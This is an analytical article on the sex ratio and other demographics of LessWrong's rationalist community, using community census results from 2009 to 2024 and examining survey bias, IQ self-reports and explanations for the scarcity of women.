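# The gender and demographic make-up of the rationalist community

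## The rationalist community and how its surveys count it

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who read, write for or meet through LessWrong, a web forum that opened in 2009, and the blogs and groups that grew out of it. Its members study how human judgement goes wrong and try to correct their own, and many of them worry that advanced artificial intelligence could do great harm. Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong's readers at irregular intervals since 2009. Most respondents are white men in their twenties and thirties with a university degree, and more of them live in the United States than in any other country. Members and outsiders have long argued over why so few women take part. The question matters outside LessWrong because many of the early ideas and people in AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, came from the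 community.

LessWrong came out of Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006. The blog's other main writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. In *Rationalists*, a critical primer on the movement, Kleske (2026) starts the history earlier, with SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky launched in 2001 to discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. On Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky wrote several hundred essays about probability, cognitive bias and artificial minds. These essays, known as the Sequences, became LessWrong's founding texts. He later wrote a long piece of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and in the 2024 survey more respondents had found LessWrong through it than by any other route.

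Scott Alexander's blog and the effective altruism (EA) movement both matter for any count of LessWrong's members. Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under that pen name, was one of LessWrong's most popular authors before he moved to his own blog, called Slate Star Codex until 2020 and Astral Codex Ten (ACX) since 2021. EA tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. In 2024 about a quarter of LessWrong respondents counted themselves effective altruists and another 31% "sorta" did. The figures were almost the same for belonging to the AI alignment community, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. Kleske traces the intellectual origins of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to the rationalists. The surveys show that many readers of the forum care about AI safety, but they can't establish where the three companies got their ideas.

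### How the census works

According to *The LessWrong Community Census*, the forum's page for the series, Alexander started the LessWrong census and other users took it over when he stopped. Although it is called a census, nobody tries to reach every member. The forum's administrators have never run it. When a user called Screwtape revived the series for 2022, they asked for it to be called "unofficial", though a year later they put a banner for it on the front page. Screwtape also coordinates meetups for ACX readers, which is part of why he is interested in the numbers.

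Screwtape describes the yearly routine in *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025). He copies the previous year's questions, swaps some of them, posts the draft at the start of November and takes criticism for a month. The survey then runs through December and closes in early January. The 2025 draft had room for 95 questions, including ten under the heading of sex and gender and five for the team that runs LessWrong. Screwtape also invited questions from neighbouring groups to cover the Diaspora, meaning the blogs, chat groups and meetups to which many members had moved from about 2013 on. For the 2022 survey, by contrast, he had deliberately advertised only on LessWrong, to reach people who would see it there.

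Anyone with the link can fill in the form. In *2022 Survey Results*, Screwtape (2023) says he cannot prove that only LessWrong users take it, so he asks how many years people have spent in the community and can exclude newcomers if he needs to. He publishes counts and percentages for most questions, along with a file of individual answers. Before releasing the 2022 file, he removed everyone who had asked to be left out, around a third of respondents. Where three or fewer people had given an identifying answer, he tried to merge it into a broader category. Both steps are reasonable ways to protect privacy, but they mean that an outside analyst gets slightly different results from his and that the public file is least reliable for the smallest minorities. A larger share of Alexander's blog readers agreed to share their answers (5,500 of the 5,975 who took the 2025 survey, according to *ACX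 Survey Results 2025*), perhaps because they are less concerned about privacy or because they were asked differently.

The table gives the number of respondents for each census through 2024. The organisers' names, mostly usernames, come from LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of survey posts.

| Census | Respondents | Organiser |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | Scott Alexander |
| 2011 | 1,090 | Scott Alexander |
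| 2012 | 1,195 | Scott Alexander |
| 2013 | 1,636 | Scott Alexander |
| 2014 | 1,503 | Scott Alexander |
| 2016 | 3,083 | Elo, with analysis by namespace |
| 2017 | about 300 | namespace |
| 2020 | 61 | B Jacobs |
| 2022 | 186 | Screwtape |
| 2023 | 558 | Screwtape |
| 2024 | 279 | Screwtape |

The totals in this column depend partly on how widely the survey was publicized, so they are a poor measure of the community's size. The 2016 peak came when people were already worrying about LessWrong's decline, and Screwtape attributes it partly to users who reposted the link around the Diaspora. He attributes the later slump mainly to the break in the yearly habit, and partly to Alexander being far better known than his successors. In 2023 he tested the effect of publicity by having the survey announced in different places on different days. Two announcements produced visible jumps of roughly similar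 size: a mention on a pair of rationalist podcasts on December 11 and LessWrong's own banner on December 28. In 2024, with a busy December and less promotion, the total fell by half.

The mix of respondents may therefore change from year to year because of where the survey link was shared, even if the community has not changed. Successive censuses are also not independent samples, since a quarter of respondents in 2022 and just over half in 2024 had taken an earlier one.

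### Who counts as a member

The share of women in "the rationalist community" depends on whom the term includes. The broadest definition covers everyone who reads LessWrong, including lurkers, who never register. Narrower definitions cover only people with accounts or only people who write. Other definitions cover meetup attendees, some of whom hardly use the website, or people who call themselves rationalists, whichever sites they read.

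The 2024 census included both people who only read the forum and people who wrote for it. Of the 273 people who described how they used it, 45 read it without an account, 45 had an account but had never posted anything, and 72 had written only comments. The other 111 (41%) had written at least one post, and 74 of them (27% of the total) had reached the front page. Screwtape refused to believe that 27% of LessWrong's users had a front-page post, and he was surely right, because heavy users are more likely to answer the survey. Another sign of this is that 41% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, which run to thousands of pages.

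The difficulty goes back to the early surveys. In *2011 Survey Results*, Alexander warned that not all 1,090 respondents were people who post. He checked this using karma, the points that other users award to posts and comments. 165 respondents reported having none and 406 skipped the question, which left 519 who could be shown to have posted.

Even fewer people attend meetups. In 2024, 44 of 269 respondents attended LessWrong meetups regularly, 50 had been once or a few times, and 175 had never gone. The 2022 sample contained 19 regular attendees and 11 regular organisers. Screwtape doubted that so many of the people who come to meetups also run them, and suspected that the figures reflected who had taken the census. A count of women at a meetup therefore covers a different group from the census, and the two can differ even if both are accurate.

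The surveys also count people by whether they identify with the community. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 120 people said they considered themselves members of the LessWrong community, 112 said "sorta" and 32, about one in eight, said no. In the 2025 ACX survey, 700 respondents said outright that they identified as a "Less Wronger" or rationalist, nearly six times the number of yes answers in the LessWrong census, although the two questions differ a little. Adding the surveys together would count some people twice, since 48% of respondents to LessWrong's 2022 survey had also taken that year's ACX survey.

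### Sex at birth and gender identity

Respondents now answer two questions about sex and gender. One is "What sex were you assigned at birth?", with male and female as the answers. The other is "With what gender do you primarily identify?", with separate options for cisgender men and women (those whose gender matches their sex at birth), transgender men and women, and people with non-binary or other identities. Alexander's 2011 results put male, female and transgender respondents in a single list.

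In 2024, 23 of the 274 respondents to the question on sex at birth (8.4%) were female, while 32 of the 273 respondents to the question on gender identity (11.7%) were women, 18 of them cisgender and 14 transgender. The higher figure includes the trans women but leaves out about five people who were female at birth and now describe themselves as men, non-binary or something else.

Which count to use depends on the purpose. Counting people who were female at birth suits a question about what attracts or deters people who grew up as girls, while counting women by identity is better for a question about how the community treats the women in it. The greater risk is switching between the two counts, because a writer who took the lower figure from one year and the higher figure from the next would report that the share of women had grown by two fifths when only the question had changed.

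### Sampling error and response bias

Even if the 274 people who gave their sex in 2024 were a random sample of all LessWrong readers, the result would differ somewhat from the true share by chance. The likely size of this sampling error is measured by the standard error, which for a share *p* in a sample of *n* people is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.084 and *n* = 274, it is about 1.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small shares, gives an interval of about 5.7% to 12.3%. An interval built this way would contain the true share in about 95 of 100 such samples.

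Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but halving it takes four times as many respondents. For a share of 8.4%, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way with the 61 respondents of 2020 and about 1 point with the 3,083 of 2016.

But the census is an opt-in survey, answered by whoever chooses to, and that brings in response bias, the error that arises when some groups answer more readily than others. Suppose that women who read LessWrong were half as likely as men to fill in the form. The easiest way to see the effect is through odds, the number of women for each man:

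- Observed odds: 23 women to 251 men, or 0.092.
- Women answered at half the rate of men, so each woman in the sample stands for twice as many readers as each man does.
- True odds: 2 × 23 to 251, which is 46 to 251, or 0.183.
- True share: 46 / (46 + 251) = 46 / 297, or about 15.5%.

The general rule is to divide the observed odds by women's response rate relative to men's, then convert the result back into a share. If women were twice as likely as men to answer, the true share would be only 11.5 / 262.5, or about 4.4%.

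Suppose women answered Screwtape's survey at half the rate of men, so that the true share of women was 15.5%. With ten times as many respondents and the same response rates, he would find about 230 women among 2,740 people, which is still 8.4%. The 95% interval would narrow to roughly 7.4%–9.5%, well below the true share. The larger survey would look more precise, but its estimate would be just as wrong because women would still be underrepresented among the extra respondents. The real sample is small enough that random error matters too, and correcting for the same difference in response rates would change its interval from 5.7%–12.3% to about 10.7%–21.9%.

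No one knows the actual ratio of response rates, because there is no membership list to show how many men and women could have answered. But if women made up half of the readership, men would have had to answer at nearly eleven times the rate of women to produce the 2024 figures. A twofold difference is easy to imagine in a volunteer survey, but an elevenfold one is hard to imagine without some other sign of it.

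Skipped questions and careless or joking answers are smaller sources of error, and easier to judge. Hardly anyone skips the question about sex, which comes near the start. In 2024, 274 of 279 respondents answered it, while only 66 gave an IQ score. To catch careless or joking answers, Screwtape includes an absurd question each year. In 2022 he asked for the probability that shape-shifting reptilian people control the world, and the highest answer was 7%, which suggests that few respondents were set on joking. Still, a few false answers can distort the count of a small minority. Three men ticking "female" as a joke in 2024 would have made up an eighth of the women counted, while three women ticking "male" would have made up only about 1% of the 251 men.

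## 2009 to 2014: the first five surveys

Scott Alexander published the first results on May 12, 2009, sixteen days after his first post about running a survey. According to his write-up, *Survey Results*, 160 of the 166 respondents were male, five were female and one did not say. On average they had spent 13.6 months in the community, longer than the few months LessWrong had existed, so they were largely people who had come over from Overcoming Bias.

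The survey was rough. Many people wrote in their own answers, which Alexander sorted into categories as best he could, and he gave no figures for education or country. A woman in the comments wrote that she had known she was in a minority but hadn't realised how tiny it was. With five women among 166 people, the 95% interval for the share of women is about 1.3% to 6.9%, allowing only for chance.

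The second survey came in November 2011 and ran for 33 days. Of the 1,090 people who answered, 92 were female (8.4%). Alexander called the results "abysmally male-dominated" but noted that the share of women had tripled. The rise is larger than chance would easily produce, but "tripled" is only a rough figure because the first survey had just five women. He also found that men and women differed on some of the community's more unusual beliefs. On average, men put the chance that someone then alive would reach the age of 1,000 at 24.7%, and women put it at 9.2%.

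The survey ran every year from 2012. LessWrong's index of survey posts shows that Alexander asked for criticism about two weeks before each launch, and in 2012 he got 481 comments. That year's survey ran for 23 days. It was the first in which he reported sex and gender separately, and the first with figures for country. 120 respondents (10.1%) were women.

Alexander had a vague impression that the women were younger than the men, newer to the community and more likely to have arrived through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. In the 2012 data, women and men were about the same age (27.6 and 27.7). Women made up 14% of those who had come through the story and about 10% of all respondents, a difference he thought minor. His figures for average time in the community were 21 months for women and 39 for men, but his test found no significant difference, and he wondered whether he had made a mistake.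 He probably had, because the average for all respondents was 26.7 months, which is impossible if nine tenths of them averaged 39. Men and women again differed on living to 1,000 (24.3% for men, 10.5% for women), but they gave almost the same probability that God exists.

The 2013 survey stayed open for 40 days, and the share of women fell to 9.8%. In 2014 Alexander closed the survey after 27 days, and the share rose to 11.9%.

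| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 |
| Male | 160 (96.4%) | 972 (89.2%) | 1,057 (89.2%) | 1,453 (88.8%) | 1,311 (87.2%) |
| Female | 5 (3.0%) | 92 (8.4%) | 120 (10.1%) | 161 (9.8%) | 179 (11.9%) |
| Mean age | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | no figure | 60.5% | 61.2% | 61.0% | 65.3% |
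| United States | no figure | no figure | 54.9% | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| White, excluding Hispanic | 89.2% | 86.6% | 84.6% | 83.9% | 86.1% |
| Black | 1 person | 4 people | 8 people | 11 people | 12 people |

The percentages are out of all respondents, including those who skipped the question. The 2012 percentages are out of the 1,185 people in Alexander's breakdowns, ten fewer than the total he announced. The education row is the sum of his figures for bachelor's, master's, professional and doctoral degrees.

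Britain came second to the United States in the three surveys with country figures, at 8% or 9% of respondents, followed by Canada, Australia and Germany. Relative to population, Finland ranked above the United States in 2013, with one respondent for every 155,000 people compared with one for every 351,000, although the Finnish figure rests on 35 people. Between 37% and 43% of respondents in the four later surveys were students, which helps to explain why more than a third had no bachelor's degree. Practical computing work, as opposed to academic computer science or AI, was the most common profession from 2012 on, at about three respondents in ten.

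### How the questions changed

The single list used in the 2011 survey left seven transgender respondents out of both the male and female totals. This can explain little of the later rise in the share of women. Even if all seven had been female at birth, the 2011 figure would have been 9.1%, compared with 11.9% in 2014.

In these years, counting people who were female at birth also gave nearly the same total as counting people who identified as women. The respective totals were 120 and 121 in 2012, 161 and 160 in 2013, and 179 and 174 in 2014. But the two counts included different people. In 2014, 150 respondents were cisgender women and 24 were transgender women, so about 29 of the 179 who were female at birth did not identify as women or did not give a gender. The totals were close because those 29 nearly offset the 24 transgender women, which was no longer the case by 2024.

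Race is harder to track from year to year. Alexander reported that 93.6% of respondents in 2009 were white, but he left out the eight people who had not given their race. Including them lowers the share to 89.2%. In 2011 he wrote that the non-white share had risen from 6% to just below 10%, but part of that rise came from calculating the two percentages differently.

The Hispanic category caused more trouble. In 2011, a reader had asked whether a Spaniard should choose white or white Hispanic. In 2013, 73 people chose "White (Hispanic)". In 2014, when the list had a single "Hispanic" category, only 32 chose it, though the total number of respondents had fallen by just 8%. The form for *SSC Survey*, a closely related survey that Alexander gave his blog's readers in 2014, described "Hispanic" as a mostly American term for people with roots in Mexico, Central America and South America. If LessWrong's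 readers saw the same note, some Europeans who had ticked the Hispanic box in 2013 may have switched to the white one. This could easily explain the apparent rise in the non-Hispanic white share, from 83.9% in 2013 to 86.1% in 2014.

On the same form, people with more than one possible country were told to pick the one they most identified with. An American living in Berlin could therefore count as American, so the country figures are only a rough guide to where people lived.

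The surveys grouped people without a bachelor's degree differently from year to year. In 2011 Alexander put everyone without a degree into one group of 418 people, or 38.3%. In 2012 he listed high school (28.1%), a two-year degree (3.6%) and none (4.6%) separately. Comparing "no degree" in 2011 with "none" in 2012 would wrongly suggest that a third of the community had graduated within a year. The share with at least a bachelor's degree avoids this problem, and it barely changed until 2014.

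The clearest evidence that an option's label can affect answers came from a question about politics. In 2014 Alexander renamed the "Socialist" option "Social Democratic" and left its description unchanged. Its share rose from 30.7% to 38.9%, while the liberal share fell from 35.5% to 27.7%. He concluded that people had simply become more willing to accept the label. Labels could also affect responses for the Hispanic category and the various gender options, although "male" and "female" are less open to interpretation than "socialist" and "liberal".

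### Turnover and lurkers

About half of the respondents in each of the last three surveys were lurkers (46% in 2012, 49% in 2013 and 50% in 2014). Alexander included people who had an account but had never written anything, though most lurkers had no account. The number of respondents who had posted in Main, the section for more polished essays, was 102 in 2012, 103 in 2013 and 102 in 2014. The surveys' growth in 2013 therefore came almost entirely from readers, commenters and people who had posted only in Discussion, the section for everything else.

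In 2012, about 75% of the people who had posted in Main had taken the previous year's survey, while about 75% of the lurkers had not. Overall, 55% of those who answered the question were taking the survey for the first time, though not all of them were new to LessWrong. Alexander combined several answers and estimated that his roughly 1,200 respondents consisted of 500 who had taken the 2011 survey, 400 who had been around in 2011 but missed it, and 300 newcomers.

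These estimates can be used to work out roughly how many people the 2011 survey missed. Of the 900 people in the 2012 sample who were already around a year earlier, 500 (56%) had taken the 2011 survey. If 56% of all readers took it, its 1,090 respondents came from a readership of about 1,960. The readership was probably larger, because people who take one survey are more likely to take the next, so the 2012 sample would overrepresent people who had taken the 2011 survey. The calculation also depends on Alexander's estimates, which he pieced together from incomplete answers.

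Alexander had other reasons to think he was missing people. Some of his friends with close ties to the community hadn't heard of the survey until he mentioned it. One spent her time in the LessWrong chat channel instead of on the site, and another mostly went to meetups. A LessWrong user had also counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments, more than twice the 622 respondents who had ever commented. Alexander inferred that about 800 commenters had either left or not taken the survey, but he couldn't tell how many had done each.

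The share of respondents who had followed the community since its Overcoming Bias days fell from 28% in 2011 to 14% in 2014. The average respondent was only half a year older in 2014 than in 2011, whereas a fixed group of people would have aged three years, so younger readers must have been replacing those who left. But the share of those answering who had taken an earlier survey rose from 45% in 2012 and 2013 to 56% in 2014, partly because there were more earlier surveys to have taken.

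The 10.1% figure for women is an average over lurkers and regular posters, who may have had different sex ratios. Women's share of those who posted could therefore have been higher or lower. When Alexander compared men and women in 2012, he looked at age, time in the community and how people had found the site, but not at whether they posted.

How long each survey stayed open also affected the totals. The 2013 survey was open for 17 days longer than the one before, but 1,506 of its responses came in the first 23 days, so the increase over 2012 was real. The fall in 2014 was probably due to the survey being open for less time. About ten people a day were still answering when Alexander closed it, and another 13 days at that rate would have brought the total almost exactly level with 2013. He thought that rate was generous, since responses usually tail off, so he allowed that there might have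 been a very small decline.

### The dispute over IQ scores

The intelligence results caused the most argument. Respondents in 2009 reported an average IQ of 146, where the population average is 100 and the standard deviation is usually 15. One commenter calculated that the median of 141.5 put the typical respondent above the 99.7th percentile and doubted that any public blog was "that elite". Another thought false scores were only slightly more surprising than lies about bench presses on a bodybuilding forum. The average fell to 140 in 2011 and then settled between 138 and 139, but people kept complaining every year.

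The argument raised two problems that could also affect other questions. Respondents might exaggerate, or people with impressive scores might be more likely to answer. Only about a third of respondents gave an IQ score in each survey from 2012 to 2014.

In 2012 Alexander asked for scores on the SAT and ACT, the two American college admission tests, which correlate with IQ and which people are less likely to misremember. He also asked respondents to take an online IQ test. The average SAT score was 1486 out of 1600, equivalent to an IQ of 144 in the conversion table he used. The ACT scores gave 143, and the online test gave 126. He distrusted the online test, partly because many people had complained that it behaved oddly, but pointed out that even 126 was far above average. He concluded that the respondents' true average was somewhere in the 130s.

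Readers soon pointed out that Alexander's conversion table predated the mid-1990s rescaling of the SAT, after which the same score corresponded to a lower rank. With a newer conversion, the 2012 average came out at about 128. A year later he used the same kind of comparison and got the same objection. The correction left some uncertainty, since one user found that respondents old enough to have taken the original SAT had scores that predicted an IQ of 140.

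In 2013, Alexander next asked which test people had taken. The 101 respondents who had taken a reputable test after the age of 15 had an average IQ of 139. Without those tested by Mensa, the high-IQ society, it was 138. He declared that the numbers had withstood every challenge and "should be presumed accurate". This does rule out the idea that worthless internet tests had inflated the average. But the 101 people were still reporting their own scores, and anyone who had taken more than one reputable test could have reported the highest score.

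Another user compared the SAT scores of people who gave an IQ with the scores of those who didn't, and found no detectable difference in 2013. In the 2012 data, respondents with positive karma reported an average IQ of 138.3. Everyone else averaged 138.4, even though this group included many lurkers and had no reputation on the site to protect. Both results are evidence against the suspicion that a boastful minority had produced the average. They don't rule out selection altogether, because the SAT comparison excludes anyone who gave no SAT score, including most people educated outside the United States.

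The best evidence came years later from people outside the community. In *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs*, Alexander called the 2014 survey's average IQ of 138 "implausibly high", because only about one person in 200 scores that well. He compared it with a 2023 survey by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online tools for better reasoning. The respondents were paid online workers, who should have been about average, but they reported a mean IQ of 130, and their SAT scores corresponded to an IQ of 134. In both surveys the IQ and SAT scores agreed, so Alexander didn't think people were simply lying.

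*The average rationalist IQ is about 122* reports that the Clearer Thinking respondents who said they had taken an IQ test before claimed an average score of 131, but averaged 114 when tested. Two self-reported scores can therefore agree closely and both be much too high, which was the weakness in Alexander's check of 2012. Subtracting the same 17 points from LessWrong's 138 gives 121, and estimates from SAT scores are similar. This assumes that LessWrong's readers exaggerated or misremembered by as much as the Clearer Thinking respondents did, which may not be true. But about 122 is easier to believe than 138, and it would still put the average respondent in roughly the top 7% of the population.

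The count of women is more reliable than the IQ scores, because people have little reason to misreport their sex and few skip the question. But none of Alexander's checks could account for people who never opened the survey.

### The evidence by the end of 2014

Women made up between 8% and 12% of respondents in four consecutive surveys, each with more than a thousand respondents. As in 2024, response bias could hardly explain the shortage. If the readership had been evenly split in 2014, men would have had to answer at more than seven times the rate of women to produce that year's result.

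It was less certain whether the share of women was still growing. It rose 3.5 percentage points between 2011 and 2014, which is more than the margin of error for the difference, about 2.3 points. The rise of 1.8 points between 2012 and 2014 is within its margin of 2.4. Both margins are calculated as if the surveys were separate random samples, which they weren't. A reader in early 2015 could reasonably have believed that women were slowly becoming more common on LessWrong, but would have needed several more surveys of the same size to be confident.

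## 2009 to 2017: the arguments over why so few members were women

LessWrong's members were arguing about why the site had so few women before anyone had counted them. In mid-April 2009, about ten days before Alexander first posted about running a survey, Yudkowsky published *Of Gender and Rationality*, which listed nine possible explanations. Before the list, he wrote that perhaps the community just happened to recruit from atheists, libertarians and technology enthusiasts, who were mostly men for other reasons. He dismissed this with "Uh huh. Sure.", but recruitment from those groups has turned out to explain more than most of the nine.

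### Yudkowsky's nine explanations

Yudkowsky first suggested that arguing might be driving women away from LessWrong. Members might disagree with one another more than was useful, which men shrugged off but women found annoying enough to leave. Or the amount of disagreement might be right, and the women who left had a mistaken dislike of conflict. In the first case, he would ask women he trusted what the men were doing wrong. In the second, he would survey female newcomers about what put them off, and soften whatever he couldn't justify removing. He admitted that he was guessing and relying on stereotypes.

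Four more explanations concerned men and women in general. Girls may grow up hearing that logic is unfeminine, or learn not to stand out while boys learn to improve themselves. Women may be naturally less interested in deliberate reasoning. Men may be naturally more drawn to strange ideas with a small chance of a big payoff. Of the remaining three, one was that male writers may attract male readers for unclear reasons. Another was that men's IQ scores may vary more than women's, which would put more men at the very top even if the averages were equal. The last was that women may be present but hard to notice, because they comment less or pick neutral usernames. Yudkowsky said the gender ratio looked less lopsided at meetups than in the comment threads.

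The sex ratio alone can't show which of these explanations is right, since Yudkowsky devised all of them to fit it. But they differ on the stage at which LessWrong loses women. Women might never hear of the site, visit once and not come back, read without writing, or join in and then leave. One woman who replied doubted that women were finding the site and leaving. She suspected that far fewer women than men found it in the first place. If so, neither of the explanations about arguing would account for the ratio.

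The thread had at least 240 comments. Several people said that the quality of the writing intimidated them, including a man who sometimes wrote and rewrote a comment, then decided not to post it. Someone who had been reading for about a year described in-phrases, jargon and a crowd ready to attack every mistake. Another commenter suggested teaching "gateway" skills, such as how to take criticism, without mentioning gender. She had been through several programmes for women in mathematics and found them lousy, because the organisers usually attracted more women by watering down whatever made the subject distinctive.

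One woman asked Yudkowsky to delete the post, saying that it made her feel singled out and that she had noticed the useful suggestions came when people asked how to welcome newcomers instead of how to welcome women. Yudkowsky said in the thread that his goal was to create rationalists, not female rationalists, but that he didn't want to lose half the audience for "some silly avoidable reason".

### Seven anonymous accounts

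In September 2012 a LessWrong user called Daenerys asked women on the site to write about their experiences, and promised to publish their submissions anonymously. She thought that men's voices drowned out women's on a site that was 90% male, and that many women kept quiet on some subjects because posting felt like swimming upstream. Other users supplied questions, such as when a man or a woman had been creepy at a social event, and which topics women had avoided for fear of the response. Eight women promised to write and seven did, producing about 18 pages in all. Daenerys told them not to hold back for politeness, sorted the material by theme and posted it in instalments.

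She estimated that each writer made up more than 1% of LessWrong's female readers, because the latest survey had counted fewer than 100 women. The 2011 survey counted 92, which fits her description, but the 2012 survey counted 120, and both surveys missed people. Seven accounts are a small sample, and the writers chose to take part.

One of them said that LessWrong felt unfriendly and that she had needed a long time to grow a thick enough skin. She said people were far quicker to point out a flaw than to say they liked something, because they showed approval by voting. She thought the project's main weakness was that Daenerys was asking the women who had stayed, and so would learn little about those who hadn't. Another writer objected to leering remarks about attractive women and contemptuous remarks about unattractive ones. She thought readers voted down anything that sounded feminist and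 voted up badly researched speculation about evolution and the sexes. She believed some claims about sex differences and didn't want to forbid such claims, but she wanted people to say "on average" when they meant it.

The most specific account was of an exchange at a meetup. A man asked a young woman whether she actually read LessWrong or whether someone had dragged her there. The writer asked if he had said this because of the woman's heels and lipstick. He said no, and explained that most women who came had been dragged along by someone. The young woman was an avid reader. She assured him that she wasn't offended, but the writer was, because he could have learned the same thing by asking how long she had been reading the site. In an update a year later, the writer called it a genuine mistake and wished she had reacted more charitably.

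In another instalment Daenerys published two submissions about misogyny and abuse, most of which had happened outside LessWrong. One writer attacked pick-up artists, men who trade techniques for seducing women, whose ideas had a following on the site. She also rejected a theory popular there, that women call a man creepy when he is unattractive or low in status. She had been bothered by an attractive man who stared at her for a long time at a party, but not by an unattractive man's friendly touch. A woman answering one of the readers' questions had the opposite experience. She found it creepy when a man who was interested in her sat close beside her on an empty sofa, but was pleased when a more attractive man did much the same later that evening.

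Readers disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted a guide to being friendlier, and others didn't want friendliness to become a duty. One submission came from a woman who enjoyed dressing up, charming men and a traditional female role. One reader suspected a hoax, and another asked why a woman without complaints should look suspicious. Another reader went through the whole series and found only contradictory anecdotes from a handful of volunteers. That criticism is fair about how common these experiences were, but less fair to the meetup account, which describes a mistake that people could easily stop making, however rare it was.

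### Tone and topics

If a combative tone kept women from commenting, women should have been scarcer among the people who wrote than among those who only read. Alexander's surveys indicate that this could explain only part of the gender gap. About 550 of the respondents in 2012 were lurkers, who read without commenting. Even if all 120 women who responded had been lurkers, they would have made up only 22% of that group. Most of the gap therefore existed among readers too, or at least among those who answered surveys.

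Tone could still have driven women away before they became regular readers, or made them leave sooner than men. The only figures on how long men and women stayed are Alexander's doubtful averages from 2012. Tone would skew the ratio only if it deterred women more often than men, and the replies to Yudkowsky show that some men found the site intimidating too. A stronger effect on women is plausible, since one commenter cited a cross-cultural study in which women scored higher on agreeableness and men on assertiveness, but nobody measured it on LessWrong. A sceptic pointed out that much ruder places online attracted more women. This doesn't rule out an effect of tone, because people will put up with rudeness for a subject they love.

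Complaints about topics were more specific. A regular commenter said LessWrong was the first place to give her the impression that men and women were opposed groups, and she blamed the discussions of pick-up artistry. She was also shocked that Yudkowsky had linked to a motivational video with a line urging men to rape women who only wanted to be friends. Yudkowsky apologised, saying he hadn't registered the line as different from the video's jokes about killing one's friends. Another user thought the filtering of readers had begun on Overcoming Bias, where Hanson often wrote about gender politics, because anyone who came to LessWrong from there had agreed with those posts, tolerated them or ignored them.

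But women's experiences differed here as well. One woman appreciated that people at LessWrong meetups judged her ideas on their merits, whereas men in some other mostly male groups had been polite about them because she was attractive. Another hid her sex on the site until she noticed that revealing it made no difference.

Rules about topics would also have driven some people away, though a forum loses some people whatever rules it chooses. Around the start of 2014, Alexander and a blogger called Apophemi disagreed over how far the rationalists should restrict debate to make their spaces more inclusive, and Alexander brought up safe spaces, which shut some people out so that others can speak freely. In *Interesting Bloggy Debate About Inclusivity*, a blogger who largely agreed with Apophemi conceded that he required enough civility on his own blog, Alas, to make debate bearable for him, and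 that this requirement drove other people away.

### The recruitment pool

The explanation Yudkowsky dismissed is the easiest to test with numbers. If LessWrong draws its members from mostly male fields, and men and women in those fields are equally likely to join, the share of women on LessWrong should match the share in those fields. In the 2024 census, which has the best recent figures on members' work, 57.7% of respondents worked or studied in computing or AI, 6.0% in mathematics and 4.1% in engineering.

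Alexander's essay *Contra Grant On Exaggerated Differences* (2017) puts women at about 20% of American computer science and engineering students and about 45% of mathematics majors. Multiplying each field's share of respondents by its share of women, then adding the results, gives the expected share of women among respondents.

| Field | Share of 2024 respondents | Women in the field | Expected women, as a share of all respondents |
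|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and AI | 57.7% | 20% | 11.54% |
| Mathematics | 6.0% | 45% | 2.70% |
| Engineering | 4.1% | 20% | 0.82% |
| Total | 67.8% | | 15.06% |

In the survey, 8.4% of respondents were female at birth. Even under the unrealistic assumption that the other 32.2% of respondents were all men, these three fields alone should have supplied nearly twice as many women as the whole survey contained. If the other fields had the same share of women as these three combined (22.2%), the expected share for the whole survey would also be 22.2%. If women made up half of the other fields, it would be 31.2%. Those two shares correspond to 61 and 85 women among the 274 people who gave their sex, compared with the actual 23.

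In 2024 there was about one woman for every 11 men (0.092 women per man). The pool explains a factor of between 2.2 and 3.5 in that ratio, which leaves a factor of three to five for other causes to explain. Response bias could be one of them. If women answered the survey at half the rate of men, the remaining factor would be between about 1.6 and 2.5.

The result changes little under different assumptions. Alexander notes that many women who major in mathematics go on to teach in schools, and that postgraduate mathematics is about as male as computer science. Using 20% as the share of women in mathematics lowers the bare minimum from 15.1% to 13.6%. Using the mix of professions in *2022 Survey Results* (59.1% in computing and AI, 8.4% in engineering and 5.1% in mathematics) gives a minimum of 15.8%. The larger uncertainty is that the figures describe American students, while the census covers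 working people of all ages from many countries. For the pool to explain the whole shortage of women, though, women would have to make up only about 8.5% of people in computing, even if there were none in the other 32.2%. The only figure that low in Alexander's essay is for British school pupils taking computing, 8% of whom were girls.

A narrower pool would fit better. Few programmers read long essays about probability for fun, and those who do may be more heavily male than programmers as a whole. The respondents to the 2009 survey were nearly all men, and most had come from Overcoming Bias, so LessWrong may have inherited that blog's readers. But that leaves the blog's own readership unexplained. And the more precisely the pool is defined as people who like what LessWrong publishes, the more circular the explanation becomes.

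Users of a forum for interactive fiction, text-based stories that the player takes part in, answered a volunteer survey at the end of 2025. In the thread *Full Intfiction Demographic Survey*, one user reports that only around 18% of the forum's users were female. That's about twice LessWrong's share and close to the figure for computer science students. This is one forum with its own response bias, but it suggests that an online hobby with a technical side doesn't have to be much more male than the technical professions.

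### How people found the site

A LessWrong user reanalyzed the 2011 survey data to compare how women and men had discovered the site. The last column below is approximate because it combines these percentages with that year's totals of 92 women and 972 men.

| Route to LessWrong | Women who came this way | Men who came this way | Women's share of the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcoming Bias | 18% | 29% | 6% |
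| Other blogs | 13% | 24% | 5% |
| Search engines | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| A friend | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story | 33% | 17% | 16% |

Women were about three times as common among people who came through a friend or the story as among those who came through blogs. Both groups found the same tone and topics on the website, so a hostile climate there can't easily explain the difference. This is good evidence that the pool of potential readers matters, and that it depends on which blogs they come from as well as on their professions. Some of the percentages are based on fewer than 20 women, so they could easily be off by a few points.

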